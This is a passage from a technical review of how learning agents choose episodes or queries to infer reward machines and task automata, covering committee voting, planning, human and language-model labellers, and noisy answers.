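Suppose A1 is true. The committee disagrees about kg, so the robot tries it and the environment rejects it. Only A4 remains, and a learner that stops at one candidate will conclude that the map is enough. If the robot then fetches only the map, it fails. No two-state automaton now fits, so the learner moves on to three states, where it finds A2 and the counter that labels the robot's episodes the same way A1 does. But if the robot goes back to kmg, which has always worked, nothing contradicts A4, and the learner stops looking because its small committee has only one candidate left.

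A committee's votes can be useful even if every member is wrong. In *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, Heule and Verwer considered it unlikely that their program would recover the true DFA from the sparse StaMinA data, so they generated many automata by adding randomness to the merging and let them vote on new strings. On the hardest problems, with 50 events and an eighth of the original data, their full method reached 95% accuracy, compared with 52% for standard state merging. A better merging rule and the solver accounted for part of the improvement. Such high accuracy is enough for predicting labels, but it does not justify eliminating candidates until one is left and treating that one as the task.

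An automaton can make the same mistake and still test well. In *Testing The Performance Of Minimal Models Trained On Sparse Data*, another bachelor's thesis, Pieters (2025) used a solver to find the smallest DFAs for sequences sampled from ten-state targets. Of 84 learned automata that labelled every test sequence correctly, 11 described a different language from their target. The test sequences came from the same sampling procedure as the training sequences, so behaviour that was rare in training was also rare in testing. Pieters describes an automaton with only one possible event that rejects only sequences of length ten. The procedure would produce sequences longer than that less than 2% of the time.

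A learner can protect itself by including some candidates that are larger than necessary and giving them less weight. In the example, adding the three-state automata would bring in A2 and the counter, and mkg would no longer score zero. The learner can also occasionally test an episode on which the whole committee agrees. Only such an episode can prove every member wrong at once, but it provides no information if the correct automaton is on the committee, so every score based on the committee's votes ranks it last.

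## Getting an agent to carry out the chosen episode

Bongard and Lipson's program could submit any string and get its label at once. A robot has to produce an episode by acting, and its actions don't always have the intended effect. Once the learner has chosen kg, the robot still needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy has to get the robot to the key and then to the gate without picking up the map on the way.

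### Planning toward a split vote

The joint machine, which tracks the current state of every committee member, can also guide the robot. The learner pairs each cell of the environment with each joint state and gives the robot an artificial reward for reaching the gate in a joint state where the vote splits. If this reward is the expected information gain, it is 0.97 bits after k or m, 0.72 bits after mk, and zero after km or if the robot has picked up nothing.

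Let V(s, u) be the most information the robot can expect to gain from cell s and joint state u. At the gate, V equals the artificial reward. In every other cell,

V(s, u) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, u′),

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the robot from s to s′, and u′ is the joint state after any event on that step. Standard planning programs solve such equations by starting from a guess and improving it repeatedly. If the robot doesn't know the probabilities, it can use Q-learning on the same combined states. The learner computes the artificial reward from the committee's votes, so it can also reuse steps recorded in earlier episodes.

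In a grid of 100 cells, the five candidates need about 500 combined states, one for each pairing of a cell with one of the five joint states the robot can reach. Multiplying the automata's state counts would give 9,600. The joint state also shows which items the robot has taken, so the planner needs no separate record of them. If the committee's members have less in common, the learner could plan with just two that disagree. Two five-state automata and 100 cells give at most 2,500 combinations.

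The artificial rewards are valid for only one label. If the environment accepts kg, the reward for mkg drops to zero and the learner must compute a new policy. With reward machines, the learner can instead reward the robot at the first step where the members predict different rewards, and replan before the episode ends.

### Slips and failed attempts

Suppose the map is ten steps from the start and the gate is ten steps beyond the map. Halfway to the map, the robot has a 20% chance of slipping onto the key and picking it up. A robot that insists on mg must then start again. If an attempt succeeds with probability α, a successful attempt takes c₁ steps and a failed one takes c₀ steps including the reset, the expected total is

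c₁ + c₀(1 − α)/α.

With one step for the reset, this is 20 + 6 × 0.25 = 21.5 steps for 0.97 bits, or 0.045 bits per step.

A robot that plans toward a split vote among the candidates does not need to start again after the slip. It is then in joint state k, where going straight to the gate also yields 0.97 bits. If the gate is eight steps away, that episode takes 13 steps, and the average over both cases is 18.6 steps. The robot therefore gains 0.052 bits per step, and every attempt gives a useful label.

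Dividing by expected steps also keeps the robot from pursuing unlikely episodes. If an episode worth 0.97 bits depends on three particular slips and occurs once in 8,000 attempts of 20 steps, it yields about 0.000006 bits per step. A reliable 30-step route to mkg yields 0.024 bits per step, although its label is less informative.

To find the policy with the best ratio, the planner can subtract a penalty of λ bits for each step from the expected information and maximise the result. It raises λ if the maximum is positive and lowers λ if it is negative. When the maximum is zero, λ is the highest achievable rate. The penalty also determines when the robot should give up on an episode. After km, no continuation can divide the candidates' votes, so the robot should reset at once if it can. This rule is still greedy and looks only one label ahead. Dasgupta's guarantee does not carry over directly,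 because it assumes that the learner can get any episode on demand with equal effort.

### Waiting for a contradiction

Existing systems gather evidence in other ways. In joint inference, an algorithm Xu and colleagues published in 2019, the agent runs Q-learning with the smallest machine that fits the stored episodes that contradicted earlier machines. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, but never looks for an episode that would distinguish between candidate machines. It continues until an episode contradicts the current machine too.

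After each contradiction, the agent replaces its machine with one that is at least as large as the old one, no larger than the true one, and different from every earlier one. Since there are only finitely many machines up to the true machine's size, the agent can revise its machine only finitely many times. The proof sets no limit on how long the agent may wait between revisions.

The experiments added three shortcuts:

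- The agent collected contradictions in batches and inferred a new machine at most once every 100 episodes in the traffic task and once every 30 in the others.
- When a state of the new machine was equivalent to one in the old machine, the agent kept the values it had learned for that state.
- A fast state-merging program replaced the search for the smallest machine, which gave up the guarantee of convergence.

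Joint inference learned the office tasks within 150,000 steps, while the two baselines had reached only 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000. In four construction tasks on a 21 by 21 grid modelled on Minecraft, joint inference needed up to 400,000 steps, while the baselines had reached half the optimal reward after 600,000. These results are averages over ten runs. One baseline recorded which events had occurred but not their order, and the other was a hierarchical method that learned which subtask to attempt next. Neither learned a machine, so the comparison shows that learning one helps but doesn't test whether waiting for contradictions is a good way to learn it.

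*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* still uses this approach, keeping a single hypothesis but adapting the test for contradictions to noisy rewards. If noise can change a reward by at most ε, two rewards that differ by more than 2ε cannot come from the same transition.

### Paying the agent to answer queries

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* presents AFRAI-RL, an algorithm that gives the agent specific sequences to try. It uses L* to infer the machine. The agent answers each membership query by acting to find out whether a certain sequence of events produces a certain sequence of rewards, for example whether m and then g give 0 and then 1.

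For each query, the algorithm builds a small reward machine that gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever the next event in the query occurs. The agent learns one set of values from these rewards and another from the environment's rewards. It stores the episodes it produces, and since every prefix of a stored episode counts as evidence, one run can answer several queries. Once L* has enough answers to build a candidate machine, the agent acts on that machine until an episode contradicts it, so equivalence queries still depend on waiting for a counterexample.

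The query machine ignores wrong events, so for the query mg the robot earns the same total reward for kmg as for mg. If the shortest route to the map passes over the key, a robot that prefers early rewards will learn to take that route and produce mg only by accident. A machine that stopped giving rewards after the first wrong event would avoid this problem.

The experiments used three office tasks, in which the agent had to visit marked places in a given order, and two Minecraft tasks. Each result is an average over ten runs.

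| Task | Steps per episode | Steps until AFRAI-RL was optimal | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 200 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Office: b, c, a, repeated | 800 | 1,800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 800 | 4,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Hammer: string, stone, iron, stone, workbench | 400 | 190,000 | 400,000 |
| Spear: string, stone, wood, string, workbench | 400 | 170,000 | 250,000 |

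The baselines were joint inference with a SAT solver, another method that learns reward machines, and PPO, a standard deep-learning algorithm that received a history of past states. Only joint inference reached an optimal policy, and only on the third office task, after 4.5 million steps. The paper describes AFRAI-RL as 88.8% faster on that task, but 88.8% is the ratio of the two step counts, so AFRAI-RL took only 11% fewer steps.

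The baselines' failure on the first office task is strong evidence for asking queries, because they had five times as many steps as AFRAI-RL needed. Their failure on the second task is weaker evidence. Training ran only 11% longer than AFRAI-RL needed, so a slightly slower method would also have counted as a failure.

L* does not account for how hard a query is to carry out, so an agent may spend hundreds of episodes attempting a sequence that would rule out few candidates, even when a more informative sequence would be easy to carry out.

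### Computing the best strategy for a query

If the agent already knows how its actions affect the environment, it can calculate how to produce a query instead of learning by trial and error. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) combines L* with this kind of planning. The planner pairs each environment state with the number of query events produced so far, and resets the agent as soon as a wrong event occurs. A program called Storm then computes either the strategy most likely to produce the query in a single attempt or the one with the fewest expected steps, including failed attempts and resets. All the experiments used the second strategy.

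Counting failed attempts matters in the office task, where a robot asks people whether they want mail or a doughnut and gets each answer half the time. A query that requires three particular answers in a row succeeds in at most one attempt in eight, however well the robot plans.

When L* proposes a machine, the agent computes the best strategy for it and compares the strategy's predicted average reward per step with a value that an expert considers achievable. If the prediction is lower, the agent takes random actions until it finds a contradiction. Otherwise it follows the strategy, and Rens and colleagues prove that it will eventually either receive the predicted average or find a contradiction.

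The expert's value helps detect hypotheses that are too strict. Suppose the true task is A4 ("map"), but the robot believes A2 ("key, then map"). It keeps doing kmg and receives every reward it predicts, so its rewards don't reveal the error. If kmg takes 45 steps and mg takes 20, the robot expects one reward per 45 steps. An expert who knows that one reward per 25 steps is possible can reveal the error without knowing the task automaton.

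Rens and colleagues tested three small domains in which each action had a 5% chance of leaving the agent where it was.

| Domain | Membership queries | Counterexamples | Best reward per step | Expert's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt with a map | 835 | 509 | 9.884 | 9 |
| Office deliveries | 6,060 | 152 | 0.383 | 0.3 |
| Two kinds of marked cell on a 5 by 5 grid | 850 | 248 | 0.1624 | 0.15 |

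The query and counterexample figures are averages over ten runs for the first two domains and five for the third. The counterexample figures are puzzling, because L* needs at most one counterexample per state and the treasure-hunt machine has only five states.

The method learned the correct machines and earned far more reward than a deep Q-network, but the network had no model of the environment, and its summary of the past included counts of events but not their order. The 2021 conference version covers only the first and third domains. In it, Rens and colleagues say the network's results on the treasure hunt were erratic mostly because they depended on whether it happened to encounter the right sequence.

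One of the proofs by Rens and colleagues uses a construction that could be adapted to plan toward a split vote. It combines the environment with the true machine and the hypothesis, and adds a state that the agent enters when the two machines give different rewards. An agent cannot plan with this construction as it stands, because it does not know the true machine. But if a second candidate replaced the true machine, Storm could compute the quickest route to a disagreement between the two candidates. Rens and colleagues use the construction only to prove their guarantees, and their agent searches for contradictions by acting randomly or by following its current hypothesis.

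### Sequences that never occur

L* may query kkg, which the robot can't produce in a building with one key. Rens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the agent can produce every query. If the agent couldn't produce one, their planner would compute a success probability of zero and could at least report the problem before the agent moved.

Because the environment is unknown, AFRAI-RL limits each query to 500 episodes. If these bring no answer, it records "no" and moves on, then corrects the record if the sequence turns up later. In the first office task, 500 episodes amount to 100,000 steps, half of what the agent needed to learn the whole task. In the Minecraft tasks, the agent succeeded after the equivalent of 475 and 425 episodes, so either no query had reached the limit by then or the step counts leave some episodes out.

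A wrong "no" for a rare sequence can mislead the learner until the sequence occurs. For an impossible sequence, the answer does not affect the robot's behaviour in that environment, but it can make the automaton larger. Recording kkg as rejected would force the learner to build the four-state A1 when the three-state counter would be enough.

In *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2021) treat missing evidence more cautiously. They study tasks with random rewards, such as delivering coffee to an office that rejects 10% of cups because the machine made them too weak. Their agent tries each query a fixed number of times and records the rewards for every prefix of every episode, including sequences it did not intend to produce. In the proposed machine, any transition with too few observations leads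 to a special failure state. An episode that reaches this state counts as a counterexample and leads to more queries, so the learner treats the transition as unknown instead of assuming an answer. Their query machine has the same flaw as the one in AFRAI-RL, which is that it ignores wrong events.

A plan toward a split vote avoids impossible queries from the start, because it searches only combinations that the robot can reach.

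### Disagreement in ordinary reinforcement learning

Agents that explore by disagreement are already common in tasks without automata. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, train an ensemble of models to predict the next state and reward, and give the agent a bonus of

Σ_j log(1 + σ_j²/σ²),

where σ_j measures how much the models disagree about the j-th predicted quantity and σ² is the variance of the noise. The sum is an upper bound on the information gained about the environment. In the simplest version, the agent usually takes the action that promises the most reward, and occasionally the one that promises the most information instead of a random one. The full method performed best across the control tasks they tested.

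This bonus would solve the key-and-map task only if the models' input included the history, or a summary of it such as the joint state. If their only input were the robot's position, the reward at the gate would sometimes be 1 and sometimes 0 for the same input. With enough data, the models would all treat this variation as noise and predict the same average. Their disagreement would then vanish even though A1 to A5 all remained possible.

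Sukhija and colleagues also treat the bonus as fixed, although it shrinks as the agent gathers data, and report that this works well in practice. The simplification would be riskier with automata, because a single label can reduce an episode's value from 0.72 bits to zero.

In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) give the agent a reward machine whose current state it can see, but it still has to learn the transition probabilities of the machine and the environment. They measure *regret*, the reward the agent loses compared with one that knew everything from the start. Their algorithm acts on the most favourable model consistent with the data, and its regret after T steps grows roughly as √T.

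Knowing the machine's structure reduces the bound. With O cells, A actions, Q machine states and at most E relevant events in any machine state, the bound for one version of the algorithm has a factor of √(Q²E + O²A), compared with QO√A for an algorithm that ignores the structure. For 100 cells, four actions, three machine states and three events, the two factors are about 200 and 600. The bound doesn't apply to an agent choosing among A1 to A5, because the agent cannot see which state the true machine is in.

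### The missing combination

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) counts learning as "active" if the agent can query an oracle or interact with the environment. This includes agents that never choose an episode for what it would reveal, so the term can be misleading. The paper argues that passive learning matters more in practice because many applications allow little interaction. But if the agent can act at all, limited interaction is also a reason to choose each episode carefully.

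Most parts of an agent that explores by disagreement among reward machines already exist. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) presents a Bayesian method for inferring reward machines from demonstrations, which could help to weight the candidates. A 2026 study by Shehab and colleagues comes closest to the full design. Its learner asks about gradually longer histories so that it needs less data, but it looks up the expert's action probabilities and never has to carry out the chosen history.

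As of December 2026, no published agent appears to keep several candidate reward machines, plan a route to an episode on which they disagree, carry it out despite slips, and use the result to eliminate candidates. The experiments with AFRAI-RL and those of Rens and colleagues do not isolate the effect of choosing episodes, because the methods they compare also differ in how they infer the machine or in what they know about the environment.

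## Asking a person to judge episodes

The environment gives no reward for a task such as setting a dinner table, so a robot has to get its labels from someone who knows how the table should look. A person can answer far fewer questions than a program and will sometimes answer wrongly.

### A robot that sets the table

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) describes a robot that chooses which episodes to show its teacher. Its candidate descriptions of the task are formulas in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for rules about sequences that uses operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each formula combines rules about what must never happen, what must eventually happen and which events must come before others. The robot gives every formula a probability.

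In their example, the robot can place a fork, a bowl and a plate, and it considers two formulas:

- Formula 1, with probability 0.3, requires the robot never to place the fork, to place the bowl eventually, and not to place the bowl until the plate is on the table.
- Formula 2, with probability 0.7, has the same first two rules but no rule about order.

Formula 1 is the stricter one. Every episode that satisfies it also satisfies formula 2, but the reverse is not true. (The paper's prose states this implication backwards, although the rest of the example is right.)

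After each action, the program rewrites both formulas to show what the robot still has to do. Once the plate is on the table, the rule about order is settled and the two formulas become identical, so no later action can satisfy one and violate the other. If the robot places the bowl first, formula 1 fails and formula 2 is satisfied as long as the fork stays off the table. The pair of rewritten formulas plays the same role as the joint state of A1 to A5.

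The program compiles these pairs into one reward machine. At the end of an episode, the reward is the total probability of the satisfied formulas minus that of the violated ones. Placing the plate and then the bowl earns 1, placing the fork earns −1, and placing only the bowl earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For a reward of R, the robot's estimated probability of approval is (1 + R)/2, so the verdict is most uncertain when the reward is near zero. Placing only the bowl has the reward closest to zero, with a 70% chance of approval, and its label would provide 0.88 bits of information on average.

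To produce that episode, the program changes the rewards so that the chosen final state earns 1, states on a path to it earn 0, and all others earn −1. The robot learns a policy for these rewards, carries it out and asks the teacher whether the result is acceptable.

If the robot chose episodes only to get approval, it would always place the plate and then the bowl, because that satisfies both formulas. It would never learn whether the task requires the plate, just as the key-and-map robot learns nothing new by repeating kmg.

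This design is close to an agent that plans toward disagreement among reward machines, but its candidates are formulas built from a fixed template, and a person supplies the labels. In the experiments, each action selects an object to place or a location to visit, so the chosen episode is much easier to carry out than a route across a slippery grid.

### What the queries added

Ankit Shah and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with up to five locations to visit and five to avoid. A simulated teacher gave two demonstrations of a randomly drawn task. The robot then received between one and six further episodes, of one of three kinds:

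- episodes that the robot chose for their uncertainty, with the teacher's verdicts
- episodes that the robot produced by acting at random, with the teacher's verdicts
- additional correct demonstrations by the teacher.

Ankit Shah and colleagues did 200 runs for each number of further episodes. They scored a formula by dividing the number of rules it shared with the true one by the number of rules that appear in either. Formulas 1 and 2 share two of three rules, so their similarity is 2/3. A robot's score was the average formula score over its beliefs.

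Chosen episodes gave the highest median similarity, and their lead grew with the number of episodes. Random episodes reduced the robot's uncertainty more slowly than chosen ones. Extra demonstrations reduced it about as fast, but often left the robot confident in the wrong formula.

The way the program updates its probabilities helps to explain that overconfidence. When an accepted episode satisfies two formulas, the program doubles the odds of the stricter one for each extra rule it contains, on the reasoning that a stricter task makes the same behaviour less of a coincidence. Suppose formula 2 is true, but the teacher habitually puts the plate down first. After three such demonstrations, the probability of formula 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.77, although the teacher has never shown that order matters. A single verdict on the bowl alone would settle the question.

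The program applies the same update to episodes that the robot chose, where the argument from coincidence does not hold. If the robot places the plate and then the bowl, both formulas predict approval, so approval should not change their probabilities. But the update would raise formula 1's probability from 0.3 to 0.46. The query rule limits this error by selecting episodes on which the formulas disagree.

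Ankit Shah and colleagues then had 27 people teach a real robot, 15 in person and 12 over video. Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three episodes chosen by the robot. In the first task, the robot had to place the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, and the fork and knife at any time. In the second, it had to place the dinner plate and then the bowl, could add the fork and knife, and was not allowed to place the small plate.

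| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Median similarity | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| True formula ranked first | 14 | 2 |
| Top formula wrong by one rule | 4 | 2 |

The median similarity over both tasks was 0.83. Every robot set the table correctly in all three of its final tests, even though only 16 of the 27 ranked the true formula first. A robot with too many rules can still produce a correct table, so these tests could not reveal unnecessary restrictions.

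Such restrictions arise easily from two demonstrations. The first task allows 20 different orders. If a participant picks two of them at random, there is an even chance that the fork and knife go down in the same order in both, and the robot may then infer a rule that the participant never intended. Questions about unusual orders could remove that rule. The study shows that people can teach the robot this way, but it doesn't show whether choosing the episodes helped them, because no participants judged randomly chosen episodes.

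Software engineers had already used similar questions to find out what people want from a program. *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction* (Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that starts with scenarios a future user has marked as acceptable or unacceptable. As it merges states, it asks the user to classify new scenarios. In the prefix tree for kmg and g, for example, merging the state after k with the state after km would make the automaton accept kg. If the user rejects kg, the merge was wrong. Each question tests one merge, and the program does not take into account how many other candidates the answer would eliminate.

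### Labels or comparisons

To label an episode, a person needs to know the boundary between success and failure. It may be easier to say which of two episodes is better. Ameesh Shah and colleagues cite studies in which people made fewer mistakes on comparisons than on labels, although each comparison gave less information. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, they let the learner ask for both labels and comparisons.

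Their assumption that a teacher never prefers a rejected episode to an accepted one has a compact form. If the teacher considers y at least as good as x, then

φ(x) ≤ φ(y),

where φ is 1 for an accepted episode and 0 for a rejected one. The teacher may also call two episodes equally good, which means that they have the same label, or decline to compare them. For kg and mg, the four possible answers have these effects:

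| Answer | Candidates eliminated |
|---|---|
| kg is better | A4 |
| mg is better | A3 |
| Equally good | A3 and A4 |
| Cannot compare | none |

Either label for kg would eliminate two or three of the five candidates. Comparing kg with kmg, a known success, can sometimes eliminate as many. If the teacher considers kg at least as good as kmg, kg must be a success too, which eliminates A1, A2 and A4. But if the teacher prefers kmg, the comparison eliminates no candidates, because kg might be a failure or just a less attractive success.

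The learner chooses between the two kinds of query as follows:

1. A SAT solver finds two candidates that fit all the labels and comparisons so far.
2. The learner collects up to four episodes that separate them. From these it picks the label query and the comparison that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case.
3. It scores each query by its cost multiplied by the share of candidates likely to remain, so a lower score is better.
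4. It estimates that share in two ways. One estimate assumes the least helpful answer other than "cannot compare", and the other averages the results of earlier queries of the same kind.
5. It draws one of the two estimates at random, favouring the one that has worked better so far, and then draws a query, favouring the one with the lower score.

The average of past results is useful because teachers differ. If a teacher often declines to compare episodes, the learner shifts toward labels.

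Ameesh Shah and colleagues tested this on a robot that already knew it had to avoid lava and reach a charging point, but still had to learn to dry off before charging if it had touched water. The teacher was a program with randomly generated preferences, and it declined to answer about a tenth of the comparisons. As labels became more burdensome relative to comparisons, the robot needed about two additional comparisons (2.03 on average) for each label saved. This trade is worthwhile if a person finds a label more than twice as burdensome as a comparison.

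On the same task, L* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries beyond what the robot already knew. The mixed method used more queries in total, but it needed fewer than 11 labels once a label was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison.

The number of comparisons per label saved varied widely across the Tomita languages, seven small automata that researchers use as a standard test. The results below are averages over 20 trials in which a label counted as much as eight comparisons. The last column gives the comparisons per label saved.

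| Language | Labels, labels only | Labels, mixed method | Comparisons | Comparisons per label saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

For languages 4 and 7, the mixed method needed more than eight comparisons for each label it saved, so it took more effort than using labels alone, even by its own measure. The learner looks only one query ahead and considers very few episodes, so it can keep requesting comparisons that each seem worthwhile but together take more effort than they save. The problem gets worse as the automaton grows. In a six-state version of language 4, the learner used 219 comparisons to reduce the number of labels to 24, which is more than most people would tolerate.

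### Learning without any labels on request

Hsiung and colleagues go further with REMAP, a variant of L* that asks the teacher to compare two sequences and never to label one. REMAP enters an unknown wherever L* would record a label. If the teacher considers two sequences equal, REMAP merges their unknowns. If the teacher prefers one, REMAP records an inequality. Once REMAP has enough answers to determine the states and transitions, a solver assigns outputs that satisfy all the inequalities, and REMAP submits the resulting automaton to the teacher.

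Comparisons alone cannot determine every output. They cannot distinguish an automaton that accepts everything from one that rejects everything, because both rank all sequences equally. With reward machines, a ranking of three outputs does not show whether their values are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. REMAP therefore relies on the teacher to give the correct output with each counterexample. Every counterexample reveals either a missing state or the value of an output, so learning an automaton with n states and r possible outputs takes at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries. For A1, which has four states and two outputs, the limit is five.

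To fill its table, REMAP sorts the sequences by preference. Sorting N sequences takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to N ln N, whereas L* would need N labels. Across 14 office and crafting tasks, the count closely followed 0.21 N ln N. By that formula, REMAP needs about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 sequences and 19,500 for 10,000, so the number of comparisons REMAP needs for each label L* needs grows slowly.

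REMAP always found the correct reward machine when it had exact equivalence queries. When random tests replaced those queries, it became more reliable with more tests. But the teacher was again a program that never contradicted itself. A real person's preferences would soon cause problems. For example, if a person ranks three successful episodes by how quickly the robot finished, no automaton with only two outputs can satisfy REMAP's inequalities.

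### When the person is wrong

If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a learner that eliminates every contradicted candidate has a 40% chance of discarding the true automaton within ten labels. Ankit Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's verdicts are perfect, and their update nearly eliminates any formula that contradicts a verdict.

The episodes that a learner chooses may also be harder to judge than typical ones. Candidates that have survived several labels agree about ordinary cases and differ on unusual ones, such as a bowl without a plate, which the teacher may never have thought about. None of the studies of human teachers described here measured whether people make more mistakes on such episodes. If they do, a learner that uses an error rate from ordinary episodes would be too confident.

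Some of a teacher's mistakes contradict their other answers. Ameesh Shah and colleagues check whether a teacher prefers episode a to b, b to c and c to a, or prefers an episode they rejected to one they accepted. When no automaton fits the answers, the SAT solver identifies a group of conflicting answers. The learner can drop the group or ask the teacher to correct it. Dropping it may also discard correct answers. In a test on Tomita language 6, the number of queries needed rose with the error rate.

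Other mistakes cause no contradiction. Suppose A1 ("both items, in any order") is true, and the teacher wrongly accepts kg but labels every other episode correctly. All five labels then fit A3 ("key"), so the robot will conclude that it doesn't need the map. If A2 ("key, then map") is true, the same mistake causes a contradiction, because the teacher will reject mkg and the designer's rule does not allow kg to succeed while mkg fails. When the learner has no such rule and no limit on the number of states, labels for different episodes can never contradict one another, because some larger automaton will always fit them.

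The learner can recover from a fixed mistake only if several episodes separate the true candidate from its rivals. A1 and A3 differ only on kg, so if one of them is the true candidate, a wrong answer on kg makes the learner choose the other. A2 and A5 differ on kg, mg and mkg, so a majority of the three labels picks the right one of the two even if one label is wrong. Error-correcting codes work the same way, and the learner therefore has reason to ask a few questions that seem redundant.

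Such checks work well only when mistakes are unrelated. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) found that L* handles random errors well but handles errors that follow a pattern poorly. For example, a teacher who has forgotten that the map matters will mislabel every episode in which the map changes the correct label.

A person may also judge an episode by something that the events leave out. If the robot places the bowl upside down, the teacher may reject the episode, while the learner sees only "plate, bowl" and concludes that this order is wrong. The learner could reduce this problem by showing the teacher the events instead of the full performance. It could then also ask about imagined episodes that would be harmful to carry out.

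### Language models as labellers

A language model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) gave a model a written description of a task and asked it to label event sequences. Their learner uses a SAT solver to find two of the smallest automata that fit the labels, draws a sequence on which they disagree, and asks the model whether it is acceptable. The model may answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the answer is "unsure", the learner ignores it and asks a different question.

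The task had the same rules about lava, charging and drying off, but it now took place on an 8 by 8 grid where wind sometimes pushed the robot off course. The learner also had two demonstrations, which an existing program, Demonstration Informed Specification Search, used to guess further labels. The program looked for sequences whose acceptance or rejection would make the robot's route less surprising. In some runs, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues omitted the rule about drying off from the description.

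When the learner could not ask the model any questions, it never found an automaton that explained the demonstrations as simply as the true one. It generally did better the more questions it could ask, up to 32 per round. Even with all the rules in the description, it needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. That could mean 480 questions, which is practical only because a program answers them.

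Allowing "unsure" as an answer clearly improved the results. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure but then gave a definite answer. The learner would then build an automaton with features that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported.

The experiment also tested whether it helps to choose sequences on which candidates disagree. That method did as well as L* or better in every condition, with the largest advantage when the description was incomplete or the model could not answer "unsure". Many of the questions in L* are about individual transitions and don't help identify which of the small automata is right. Correct answers to these questions help little, and wrong ones can add unnecessary states. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L*, because L* can't skip questions and the program converted every "unsure" into "no". The comparison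 also covers only one task.

The model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which is far weaker than current models. In one recorded exchange, it approved "yellow, blue" (charging point, then water) after checking only the first of three rules. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but they cannot supply a rule that the user forgot to mention. The learner could pass the "unsure" cases to the user, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did not test this.

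Another approach is to have a language model write the whole automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried this in early experiments and got structures that seemed random. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* reports better results with GPT models, whose automata made reinforcement learning about 30% faster in two case studies. In that method, the agent uses the automaton as a hint about which sequences might earn a reward. If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the automaton rejects, the program prompts the model for a new automaton.

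### Mistakes that repetition cannot fix

Asking a language model the same question many times and taking the majority answer can fail, as Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) show in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether binary numbers were divisible by three, 30 times for each number, and for several numbers it was wrong more than half the time. When a model is usually wrong on a question, asking it more times makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority of 31 answers is right about 13% of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2%.

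Their algorithm, CAPAL, therefore keeps the first answer to each question and looks for strength in numbers elsewhere. Like L*, it adds endings to two event sequences to see whether they lead to the same state, but it uses many endings and counts how often the labels differ. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong and the errors are independent, two sequences that lead to the same state will still differ on

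2η(1 − η)

of the endings, because exactly one of the two labels is wrong. For η = 10%, that is 18%. CAPAL adds a margin for chance, which shrinks as the number of endings grows. With 100 endings and a 5% significance level, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so it treats the states as different if the labels differ on more than 32% of the endings.

This works well for states that behave differently on many endings. In a password task, however, one differing label among 100 is far below the threshold, so CAPAL will usually merge the initial and dead states until it receives a counterexample that distinguishes them. Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges on the right automaton if its counterexamples are always correct, but those counterexamples come from equivalence queries, which few teachers can answer.

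*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026), a system for controlling characters in the video game Minecraft, shows how a person might supply those counterexamples. It uses GPT-5.5 to label event sequences and CAPAL to build the automata. For a skill such as mining diamonds, CEDAR runs the automaton in the game. If the automaton reaches an accepting state but the character has not achieved the goal, that episode becomes a counterexample. For a rule such as "sleep at night", a person can also point out mistakes. Either kind of correction permanently overrides GPT-5.5's answer.

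| Rule | Human corrections | States in final automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

These numbers are encouragingly small compared with the hundreds of queries in the simulated studies, but one of the authors, who knew the system well, made all the corrections. The study therefore did not measure how many corrections an ordinary user would need, or how often two people would disagree about what a rule means.

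With the finished automata, the character found a diamond and obeyed the sleeping rule in all five trials. Four versions of agents that write their own code, tested in five trials each, never did both in the same trial. This supports using automata to enforce a rule once the system has learned it. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because the agents also differed in how they controlled the character.

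Running an automaton does not reliably expose its mistakes either. When Chen and colleagues introduced errors into correct skill automata, test runs in the game revealed the error 94% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore. They also found that counterexamples were harder to find when the error appeared only after a long sequence of events. A learner that kept both the damaged and the correct automaton as candidates could search for an episode that distinguishes them, but CEDAR keeps only one hypothesis.

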